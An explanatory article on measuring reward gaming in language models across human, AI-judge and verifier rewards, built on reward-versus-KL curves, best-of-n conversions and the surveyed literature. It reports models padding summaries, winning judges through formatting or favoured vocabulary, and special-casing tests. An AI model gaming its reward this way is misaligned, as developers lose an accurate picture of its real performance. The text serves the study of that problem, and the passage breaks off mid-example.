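# Comparing reward gaming under human, AI-judge and verifier rewards by KL divergence and best-of-n budget

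## What is being compared, and on what plot?

Reward gaming, often called reward hacking, occurs when a model raises the score used to train or select it by exploiting errors in that score, without doing the task better. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. Language models are open to it because developers finish training them with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. No scorer completely captures what the developer wants, such as a correct proof or a useful summary.

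A developer who has to pick a scorer usually chooses among human approval, an AI judge and a verifier, and would like to know which one a model will game most for the same amount of optimization. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) doubt that verifiers deserve their reputation for being hard to game. They argue that the source of the reward matters less than the fact that every scorer reduces a rich goal to one number, so very different responses can earn the same grade. Their argument explains why gaming occurs under all three rewards, but not how much occurs under each. The obvious candidate for measuring that is a plot researchers already use for one kind of reward.

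### The three rewards

A "human" reward is usually a network's prediction of human approval, and it carries the labelers' errors plus its own. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers picked the better of two summaries of the same post, and the team trained a second network on those choices (about 64,000 in the released dataset) to predict which summary a labeler would prefer. This learned reward model graded the summaries during reinforcement learning, because people could not have graded so many. The team found one of the reward model's errors by having labelers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also shortened the text, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, so a model trained against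 that score can gain by padding its summaries.

An AI judge is a language model that reads the response, often alongside a rubric or a reference answer, and returns a grade. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used a somewhat larger model as the judge. Although the judge was given the true answer, the trained model still learned to exploit the judge, and true performance collapsed. The paper gives the example of a wrong answer that earns high marks because of its formatting.

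A verifier is a program that passes or fails a response. It runs unit tests on code, and for mathematics it looks for the final answer in an agreed place, such as a LaTeX box, and compares it with the answer key. The rule-based reward that Ackermann and colleagues describe often has one term for a correct answer and another for the right format, so a correctly formatted wrong answer can earn part of the reward. Wang and colleagues point out that even a perfect answer check ignores how the model arrived at the answer, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation passes along with a valid solution.

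Developers also mix these rewards. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a reward that gives a response a bonus if it passes the verifier and an AI judge scores it above that judge's average. A curve for such a reward would not belong under either "verifier" or "AI judge".

### Proxy, truth and the gap between them

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy because it is a rule that gives every possible response a probability. The base policy is the model before optimization against the reward in question. It can be a raw pretrained model or one that has already been fine-tuned. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, started from a model they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

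The proxy reward is the score the developer optimizes, whether it comes from a person, a learned reward model, an AI judge or a verifier. The true reward is the quality the developer wants. Nobody can observe the true reward in full, so experiments use a stand-in called the gold reward, such as fresh human comparisons, a larger reward model or a stricter set of tests.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines the gap as a policy's average proxy reward minus its average true reward, and requires both rewards to share a declared scale. Wang and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their gap is negative where this one is positive. A gap can exist before any optimization: a judge that scores every response one point too high still ranks them correctly and does no harm as a target. Wahi therefore suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the base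 policy, which separates the effect of optimization from any error in the scale at the start.

Overoptimization is the stretch of a run in which proxy reward rises while true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it when they optimized a range of policies with increasing strength against an early reward model and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on. An overoptimized model does improve at the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong target.

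Gaming can also happen without overoptimization. Wahi describes a production system in which a change to the prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the quality of the model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had come to include vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision in identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change. The gap between the judge's score and true reward widened a great deal, but a search for a downturn would have missed the gaming because true reward never fell.

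Many studies instead report a hack rate, the share of responses or runs that a detector classifies as containing a hack. Hack rates don't require a common scale, but they depend on the detector. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for AI agents, used two language models to label the runs. The models agreed on 93.6% of the runs, and each matched the human label in 19 of a sample of 25 mostly difficult cases.

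### Measuring how much optimization has happened

Proxy reward and true reward supply the vertical axis. The horizontal axis needs a number for how hard the developer has pushed, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between the optimized policy π and the base policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

For each response y to a prompt, the formula divides y's probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the initial policy, takes the logarithm, and weights the result by how often the optimized policy produces y. It sums these terms over all responses, and researchers then average over prompts. With natural logarithms the divergence is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two policies are identical.

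Suppose the base policy gives one of two answers, each half the time, and training moves it to 90/10. The first answer is now 1.8 times as likely and the second 0.2 times as likely, so the KL is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. Moving from a 90/10 base to 50/50 gives about 0.51 nats, because the KL depends on the order of the two policies. This is one reason the popular phrase "KL distance" is, as Lambert notes, only a colloquialism.

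Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. Researchers instead estimate it by sampling responses from the optimized policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to each one.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL to measure how much someone has optimized, and gives a simple example. If a developer samples from the base policy until a response lands in some chosen set, the KL is minus the logarithm of the chance that a single sample lands there. For a set that the base policy hits once in a hundred tries, the KL is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The KL is the same whether the set contains excellent responses or well-disguised bad ones.

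The other common budget is the n in best-of-n. The developer draws n responses from the base policy, scores each with the proxy reward and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights. With n = 1, the output distribution is that of the base policy. As n grows, it moves away from the base policy and towards the responses the proxy ranks highest. The chance that the returned response is in the top tenth of that ranking is 10% for n = 1, 65% for n = 10 and over 99% for n = 50. In the two-answer case, if the proxy scores the first answer higher, best-of-2 returns it 75% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.13 nats from the base policy, and best-of-4 returns it about 94% of the time, with a divergence of 0.46 nats.

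The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n is widely used to convert n into KL divergence in nats, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. Because the logarithm grows slowly, best-of-n needs many samples to reach a large KL divergence. OpenAI estimates that it would take about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach roughly 10 nats, the distance its reinforcement learning typically covered before the true objective began to fall.

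### The proposed plot

The plot shows the optimization budget, measured as KL or as n, on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. It has either two curves, one for the proxy reward and one for the gold reward, or a single curve for the gap between them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave this plot its present form in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using learned reward models of different sizes, and they read the gap as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. According to Beirami and colleagues, curves of reward against KL are also the customary way to compare alignment techniques.

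The proposal is to change the curves so that one stands for human approval, one for an AI judge and one for a verifier. A developer would pick a budget, draw a vertical line there and see which reward has the widest gap. The plot would also show the budget at which each true reward peaks, which is a natural place to stop.

The ranking could change with the budget. For example, a verifier's only weakness might be an exploit that the base policy produces once in 10,000 responses, while a judge slightly overrates long answers. Best-of-100 has about a 1% chance of drawing the exploit, so at that budget the verifier would usually show no gaming while the judge would show some. Best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance of drawing it. Whole curves would therefore be more useful than a single ranking, and a verdict such as "judges are gamed more than verifiers" would need a stated budget.

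### What the plot needs before it can rank rewards

The comparison is fair only if equal budgets mean equal optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues warn against assuming this even when the reward stays the same, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to get the same effect. If a team trained with reinforcement learning against its verifier but used best-of-n with its judge, its plot would partly show the difference between the two methods. The base policy also has to be the same, or the curves start from different places. Wahi gives a small counterexample in which a policy 0.28 nats from the base has a gap of 0.15, while another only 0.013 nats away has a gap of 0.40 because it moved towards the response that the proxy overrates. An optimizer maximizing that proxy would never have picked the farther policy, so the example does not describe ordinary training, but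 it does show that KL measures how far a policy moved and not whether it moved towards the scorer's mistakes.

The gap must also be measured in the same unit for every type of reward. A learned reward model returns a number with no natural zero, a judge may grade from 1 to 10, and a verifier returns pass or fail. Multiplying a judge's scores by ten changes the gap on the plot, even though best-of-n still picks the same responses. Gao and colleagues shifted their scores so that the base policy averaged zero and rescaled them against a single gold reward. This was manageable because every proxy in their study was a reward model trained to imitate that gold model.

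The experiment must also measure the true reward equally well for every curve. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward because human labels cost too much. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check policies trained against weaker judges. If the gold reward shares a weakness with the proxy, such as overrating length, both curves rise together and the gap that should reveal gaming stays narrow. This problem seems especially likely when one language model checks another. Fresh human labels don't fully solve it, since OpenAI concedes that human preferences can themselves fail to capture what people care about.

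Finally, the tasks have to match. In practice they tend to differ with the type of reward, because developers write verifiers for tasks with checkable answers and collect human comparisons for tasks without them. Ackermann and colleagues cover all three rewards in one paper, but they test the learned reward model on summarizing Reddit posts and the judge and rule-based rewards on mathematics. If the summarization curve showed the wider gap, the cause could be the reward model, or summaries could simply leave more room for padding.

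Using only mathematics problems would fix the mismatch, since people, an AI judge and a program can all grade the same solutions. But the obvious gold reward for a mathematics problem is its answer key, which the verifier already grades against. The gap between the verifier's reward and the gold reward would therefore be close to zero almost by construction, however the model reached the answer.

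## What do reward-versus-KL curves show for learned reward models?

With learned reward models, proxy reward keeps rising as KL grows, while gold reward rises more slowly, levels off and in many experiments then falls. The KL at which gold reward peaks varies widely with the reward model's size and the amount of preference data it was trained on, so a KL budget that is safe for one reward model can be excessive for another.

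### A reward model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues needed gold scores at many points along every run. Because the effects are small, each point would have required many human labels, so they instead took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions, and treated its scores as the truth.

The team used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back 10% of these synthetic comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.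 The gold model scored the results but did not influence the optimization.

A reward model trained on comparisons gives the probability that response A beats response B as 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is the score. Adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the team had to recenter each model's scores on the initial policy. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. The proxies' training labels did not record how strongly the gold model preferred the winning response, so the team rescaled each proxy's scores until its predicted probabilities best matched softer labels that kept the gold model's confidence. They made all these adjustments after the runs.

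### The two fitted curves

The paper plots reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. An earlier paper on dialogue assistants, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), found that proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d. A simple case suggests why: shifting a normal distribution by s standard deviations gives a KL divergence of s²/2 nats, so the shift is proportional to the square root of the KL.

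Gao and colleagues found that one formula fits gold reward under best-of-n and another under reinforcement learning. In both, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first and β sets how fast the gains erode. The values of α and β differ by method and by proxy.

Gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, gold reward is αd − βd², with slope α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, gold reward is αd − βd ln d, with slope α − β ln d − β. Setting that slope to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these values of d into the reward formulas gives the peak heights.

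| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Position of the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward back at zero | d = α/β, or 4 times the peak's KL | d = exp(α/β), or about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

With invented best-of-n coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward reaches its peak of one standard deviation at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples. It would return to the initial policy's level at 16 nats, but reaching that would take about 24 million samples per prompt. If the proxy reward rises by 1.2 for each unit of d, it is 2.4 at the gold peak, which is 1.4 above gold reward. At 1 nat, or about six samples, the proxy is already 0.45 above gold reward, even though gold reward is still rising quickly. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, also invented, the reinforcement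 learning formula peaks at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. When they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, the gold scores followed the predicted curve. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably fails close to the initial policy. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes that slope finite, but the team found that this version extrapolated much worse.

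Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It eventually grows roughly linearly in d, but a straight line fit the best-of-n data poorly. They therefore give a formula only for the gold reward, and anyone plotting the gap between the two still has to measure the proxy reward.

These curves also average over many prompts, and on a single prompt the gold score can fall and then recover. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it picked an answer about tornadoes that scored −0.34, and from 30,000 one about potholes that scored 0.55, while the proxy score rose throughout. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, expected true reward has at most one interior turning point as n grows,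 and it works out when the same holds for KL. Under those conditions, a developer who sees average gold reward start to fall has no reason to expect it to recover with more samples.

### Why gold reward falls, and what moves the peak

Random scoring errors alone would not produce a peak. Suppose a response's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that selecting on the score then raises true quality by a fixed share of the proxy gain:

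share = Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the proxy's error has a third of the variance of true reward, 75% of every proxy gain is a gain in true reward. The gap between proxy and true reward grows with optimization, but true reward never falls.

The team attributes the downturn, and most of β, to responses unlike those the proxy trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The experiment did not separate the two kinds of error, so this reading of β is an interpretation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* offers some support from human comparisons. Its final preference model, the paper's term for a learned reward model, agreed with raters on 74% of comparisons from the base data, 70% from best-of-n outputs and 67% from models trained with reinforcement learning. However,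 agreement may have fallen only because the better responses were closer in quality and so harder for anyone to rank.

The effect of limiting KL also depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that limiting KL is enough to guarantee good outcomes when errors are independent of true reward and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL from the base policy shrinks towards zero. A KL budget cannot rule out such a policy, so the smooth curves Gao and colleagues found are not guaranteed for every scorer.

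Larger proxies were harder to game. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the team could hold α constant across all sizes and let only β fall. A small drop in β moves the peak a long way because the KL at the peak grows exponentially with α/β. For example, if α were 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7.4 to about 20 nats.

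Policy size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that the shape of the curve depends more on the proxy's errors than on the policy's size.

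### How the peak depends on preference data

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train each proxy. More data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly than they had with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed barely better than chance. Training a proxy on four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

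*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law in which the achievable gain in gold reward scales as √min(K, ln M), where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The smaller of K and ln M limits the gain.

The theory treats optimization as selecting among possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each suits a given prompt with probability p. The base policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its average reward is the mean of the distribution. The optimized policy chooses after seeing the comparisons, and the proof gives two upper bounds on its gain, G.

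One ceiling comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the base policy. Let f be t times a response's reward above the mean, for some positive number t. Because the rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Hence tG ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

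G ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives G ≤ σ√(2K). Gold reward can therefore rise by at most two standard deviations at a KL of 2 nats, and by at most four at 8 nats. Gao and colleagues had measured the same square-root growth at low KL.

The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses. The policy has no information about any other response, so the expected reward of choosing one is the mean. If a fraction p of the responses in the data suit the prompt, the policy can at best find the highest-reward response among about 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean, however large the KL budget. If every response suits every prompt, 600 comparisons cap the gain at 3.8σ and 300,000 cap it at 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%.

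Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a factor of about √2 of these ceilings when both budgets are large. They conclude that K should grow in step with ln(pM). By that rule, ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3 nats, or using roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-n.

The theory shows where gold reward stops rising, but not why it then falls. Its proxy equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so the proxy's scores are right on average for any policy that uses only the prompt and those comparisons. Optimizing this proxy harder therefore does not lower gold reward on average, but this is not guaranteed for a trained network.

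Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples per prompt (a KL divergence of about 8 nats) and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. When the labels had no noise, a linear fit of those peaks against √ln M had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. When the team drew labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, which changed about a third of them, R² fell to about 0.95 or 0.96.

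The fit clearly rules out some alternatives to √ln M. For the smallest proxy without label noise, R² was 99% for √ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. It was also 99% for ln M, so the evidence is stronger for logarithmic growth than for the square root, although the two larger proxies did favor the square root. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may have come from more varied prompts. The team did not train a policy, but used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses to approximate the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

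### Two reward models at the same KL

The safe budget therefore depends on how much data trained the proxy. The earlier invented best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats. Suppose more data lowers β from 0.25 to 0.167 while α stays at 1. The peak then moves to 9 nats, where the gold reward is 1.5 with the better-trained proxy but has fallen to 0.75 with the original. Comparing the two only at 9 nats would make the original look far easier to game, although both are the same type of reward.

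Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured such a difference at a fixed n. They trained proxy reward models from three model families on 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. Their capture index is the share of the gain in proxy reward that gold reward does not match, with both gains measured in standard deviations. At best-of-64, or about 3.2 nats of KL, the mean index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. Changing the policy's model family changed the index by at most 0.07 at any data size, which fits the weak effect of policy size in the earlier study.

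Reward models trained on the same number of comparisons can still differ in accuracy. With 20,000 comparisons each, the proxy built on Alibaba's Qwen3 picked the preferred response in 86.6% of held-out pairs, against about 79% for those built on Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. The team cut the Qwen proxy's data to 3,000 comparisons to match the others' accuracy. The label on a learned reward model's curve would therefore need to include the underlying model as well as the amount of data.

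The downturn does not always occur, either. Wang, Du and colleagues did not see gold reward rise and then fall under best-of-n with up to 256 samples, a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats. In their first reinforcement learning run, gold reward improved until step 370 of 600, then stayed flat while proxy reward kept rising. They attribute the plateau to a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of their main runs.

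Collecting new comparisons during training can also move the peak. Gao and colleagues considered a reinforcement learning run of total distance d, split into k equal rounds, with the reward model retrained before each one. Their formula implies that final gold reward rises by βd ln k compared with a single round, if α and β stay constant and the distances add up. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all previous and current rounds worked much better than the alternatives. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. Two proxies of the same size can therefore have different curves if only one was trained on the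 policy's recent outputs.

### What the gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating their curves to more capable systems. Their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they think the scaling laws may not hold for policies that can. They tested mainly one kind of task but saw similar-looking curves in a second.

The main limitation they name is that the setup omits any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. In an earlier experiment they cite, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, and the raters' labels were wrong. This cannot happen in the synthetic setup, because the gold model's preference is correct by definition. The curves therefore measure how badly a reward model imitates its labels, while a human reward also includes the raters' own errors.

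## Does one nat of KL mean the same amount of optimization everywhere?

How much one nat of KL changes proxy and true reward depends on the optimization method, response length and which responses gain probability. The curves for learned reward models were regular partly because each came from a single method.

### Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how KL accumulates. Under best-of-n, it grows roughly with the logarithm of n, because every returned response is still a sample from the base policy. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the policy the previous one produced, and without a KL penalty, the divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, a run that reaches 1 nat after 100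 steps reaches 16 nats after 400.

Some of this KL can also come from changes that affect neither reward. Suppose the base policy chooses evenly between two equally good phrasings, and after training it always uses one of them. That adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten such independent changes add 6.9 nats, more than the KL of best-of-1,000, without making the outputs better or worse. Conversely, a very small but well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL. This is why Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL.

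Best-of-n comes close to the largest gain that a given KL allows. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the σ√(2K) ceiling derived earlier to any reward whose extremes are no more common than a normal distribution's. For normally distributed proxy scores, best-of-16 raises the average by about 1.77σ at a KL of 1.84 nats, where the ceiling is 1.92σ. A reinforcement learning run at 1.84 nats has the same ceiling but may fall well short of it.

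Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as another measure of optimization, because the optimizer raises it directly. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it went on to reach a higher gold peak.

Plotting against KL removes much of the difference between methods, but only when all the curves use the same scorer. One nat does not represent the same amount of optimization across human, judge and verifier rewards, and the vertical axis also lacks a common unit across them.

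Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL from the reward during training. In their runs, the penalty made gold reward level off earlier, as early stopping would, but didn't change the gold reward at a given KL. It did raise the proxy reward at a given KL. Two runs against the same reward model could therefore have equal KL and equal gold reward but different gaps between proxy and gold reward. A plot of the gap alone would show more gaming in the penalized run, even though its responses were no worse. The team warns that this result may be very sensitive to the training settings.

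### From samples to nats

The usual conversion from n to KL, ln n − (n − 1)/n, follows from ranking the base policy's responses by proxy reward. Let u be the share of base samples that a response outranks. If no responses tie and each one is rare, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single sample. The best of n samples has a u below t only if all n samples do, which has probability tⁿ. Its u therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at that rank.

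The KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the returned responses, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n uniform draws, the average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation fails when individual responses have substantial probability. If a model answers "Paris" 90% of the time, drawing more samples cannot make that answer much more common. The formula is then only an upper bound on the KL. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. It is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is much less than 1, which makes the same response unlikely to appear twice among the n samples.

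Mroueh extends the upper bound to rewards that give several responses the same score. A pass-or-fail verifier gives only two scores, so the actual KL can be far below the bound.

The table compares the formula with the exact KL for two small sets of equally likely responses with distinct proxy scores. The last column shows how rare every response must be for Beirami and colleagues' bound to guarantee an error below 0.01 nats.

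| n | ln n − (n − 1)/n | Exact KL, ten responses | Exact KL, two responses | Highest base probability that guarantees an error below 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.73 | 0.69 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1 in 13 million |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1 in 200 million |

The guarantee is conservative, since with ten responses the formula is still accurate to within 0.01 nats at n = 4. Long free-form responses usually meet the condition because the probability of any exact wording is tiny, but short answers often don't. Beirami and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 9B on a few hand-picked prompts, including "What is the capital of France?" For the prompts whose answers varied little, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples.

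They propose an estimator that uses the base policy's probability of the returned response, ε:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · ln{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε}

Here (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance that n samples all miss that response. If the response is so rare that this chance is close to one, the estimator reduces to the usual formula. If n is so large that the samples almost always include the response, the estimator approaches ln(1/ε) and stops growing with n. For two equally likely answers and n = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, the usual formula gives 0.64, and the exact value is 0.46.

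The developer averages the estimate over many returned responses. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average never understates the KL. They found no exception in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have no proof. Individual estimates can vary widely when a rare response appears in some batches but not others.

Rare high-scoring responses also make the KL grow in stages. In one of their examples, the top-scoring response has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and four others share the remaining probability equally. The KL levels off early, then rises again at around 10,000 samples, when best-of-n starts to find the top response. If that response is an exploit, a developer who stops at 1,000 samples could see both the KL and the gap level off before most of the gaming begins.

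Changing the selection rule can change the amount of optimization even when KL stays the same. In rewind-and-repeat, which Beirami and colleagues also analyze, the developer keeps sampling until a response clears a fixed proxy score. If a share w of base samples clears it, the KL is ln(1/w) and the returned response beats a fresh base sample with probability 1 − w/2. When responses are rare and never tie, best-of-4 beats a fresh base sample 80% of the time at 0.64 nats. At the same KL, w is 0.53 for rewind-and-repeat, and its win rate is 74%.

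The number of samples is also an unreliable measure of optimization when the final choice is partly random. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies soft best-of-n, which picks one of n candidates with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the KL by ln{n/[1 + (n − 1)e^(−β)]}. With β = 2 and 256 samples, the KL is at most 1.98 nats, while ordinary best-of-256 can reach 4.55 nats. At the same β, the KL of soft best-of-n stays below 2 nats however many samples the developer draws.

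### Longer responses accumulate more KL

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The chain rule for KL follows:

KL(response) = Σₜ E[KL at token t]

At each position, the KL compares the two models' next-token predictions given the same preceding text, and averages the result over text that the optimized policy writes.

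If KL averages 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token summary has a KL of 2 nats and a 10,000-token mathematical solution has a KL of 100 nats. By the usual formula, 2 nats corresponds to best-of-19 and 100 nats to best-of-n with roughly 10⁴⁴ samples, even though both policies have changed by the same amount per token. This would distort a comparison of rewards because human preference data often concerns short responses, while verifiers often grade long chains of reasoning. The verifier's curve would extend much further to the right because the responses are longer, regardless of how easily a model can game the verifier.

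Dividing KL by response length does not fully fix this. Suppose training changes a coding model's behavior at one decision, whether to solve the problem or special-case the tests, and that change contributes 2 nats. The same hack then averages 0.01 nats per token in a 200-token program but 0.0002 in a 10,000-token one. If training also makes responses longer, total KL can rise while the per-token average falls.

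Evidence suggests that training against verifiers concentrates its changes in this way. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the next-token predictions of a 32-billion-parameter base model with those of two versions trained with different reinforcement learning recipes. On answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the predictions barely differed at more than 83% of token positions for the first version and more than 98% for the second. The first version was trained without a KL penalty, so a penalty did not cause its sparsity. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, changed predictions at far more positions.

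The team then swapped tokens between the models. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's choices into the base model's answers progressively recovered the gains from training, and a similarly small number of swaps in the other direction brought performance back down to the base level. These results concern useful changes rather than hacks, but they show that a per-token average reveals little about the effect of training. *Sparse but Critical* measures change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds 0.69 nats, so its values should not be plotted on the same axis as KL.

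In a training log, "KL" can mean either the per-token average or the per-response total, and two logs are comparable only if both use the same definition. The logged number is also normally an estimate. The usual estimator averages ln(π/π₀) over sampled responses and can be negative in a small batch, even though true KL is never negative. Another estimator averages π₀/π − 1 − ln(π₀/π), which is never negative and has the same expected value when the samples come from the current policy.

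Both estimators can miss a rare hack. Suppose the base policy produces an exploit once in a billion responses, and training raises this to once in a hundred while leaving the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. The true KL is about 0.15 nats. A batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the first estimator gives about −0.01 and the second almost zero. If the batch contains exactly one exploit, both give about 0.24. The logged estimate would jump between these values even if the policy stayed the same, and it would be least informative about the exploit, which matters most for measuring gaming.

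The log must also identify the two policies and their order. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues used, implicitly penalizes the KL from a recent version of the policy to the current one. That KL can stay small while the KL from the initial policy becomes large. The order can also matter a great deal. For best-of-16, Mroueh's bounds are 1.84 nats with the optimized policy first, as in this plot, and 12.2 nats with the base policy first.

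### Equal distances, different gaps

Even an exact KL, computed the same way for every curve, does not show which way the policy moved. In Wahi's counterexample, the policy nearer the base has the larger gap. The base policy produces three outputs equally often. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a reward of 1, so the base policy already has a gap of 1/3.

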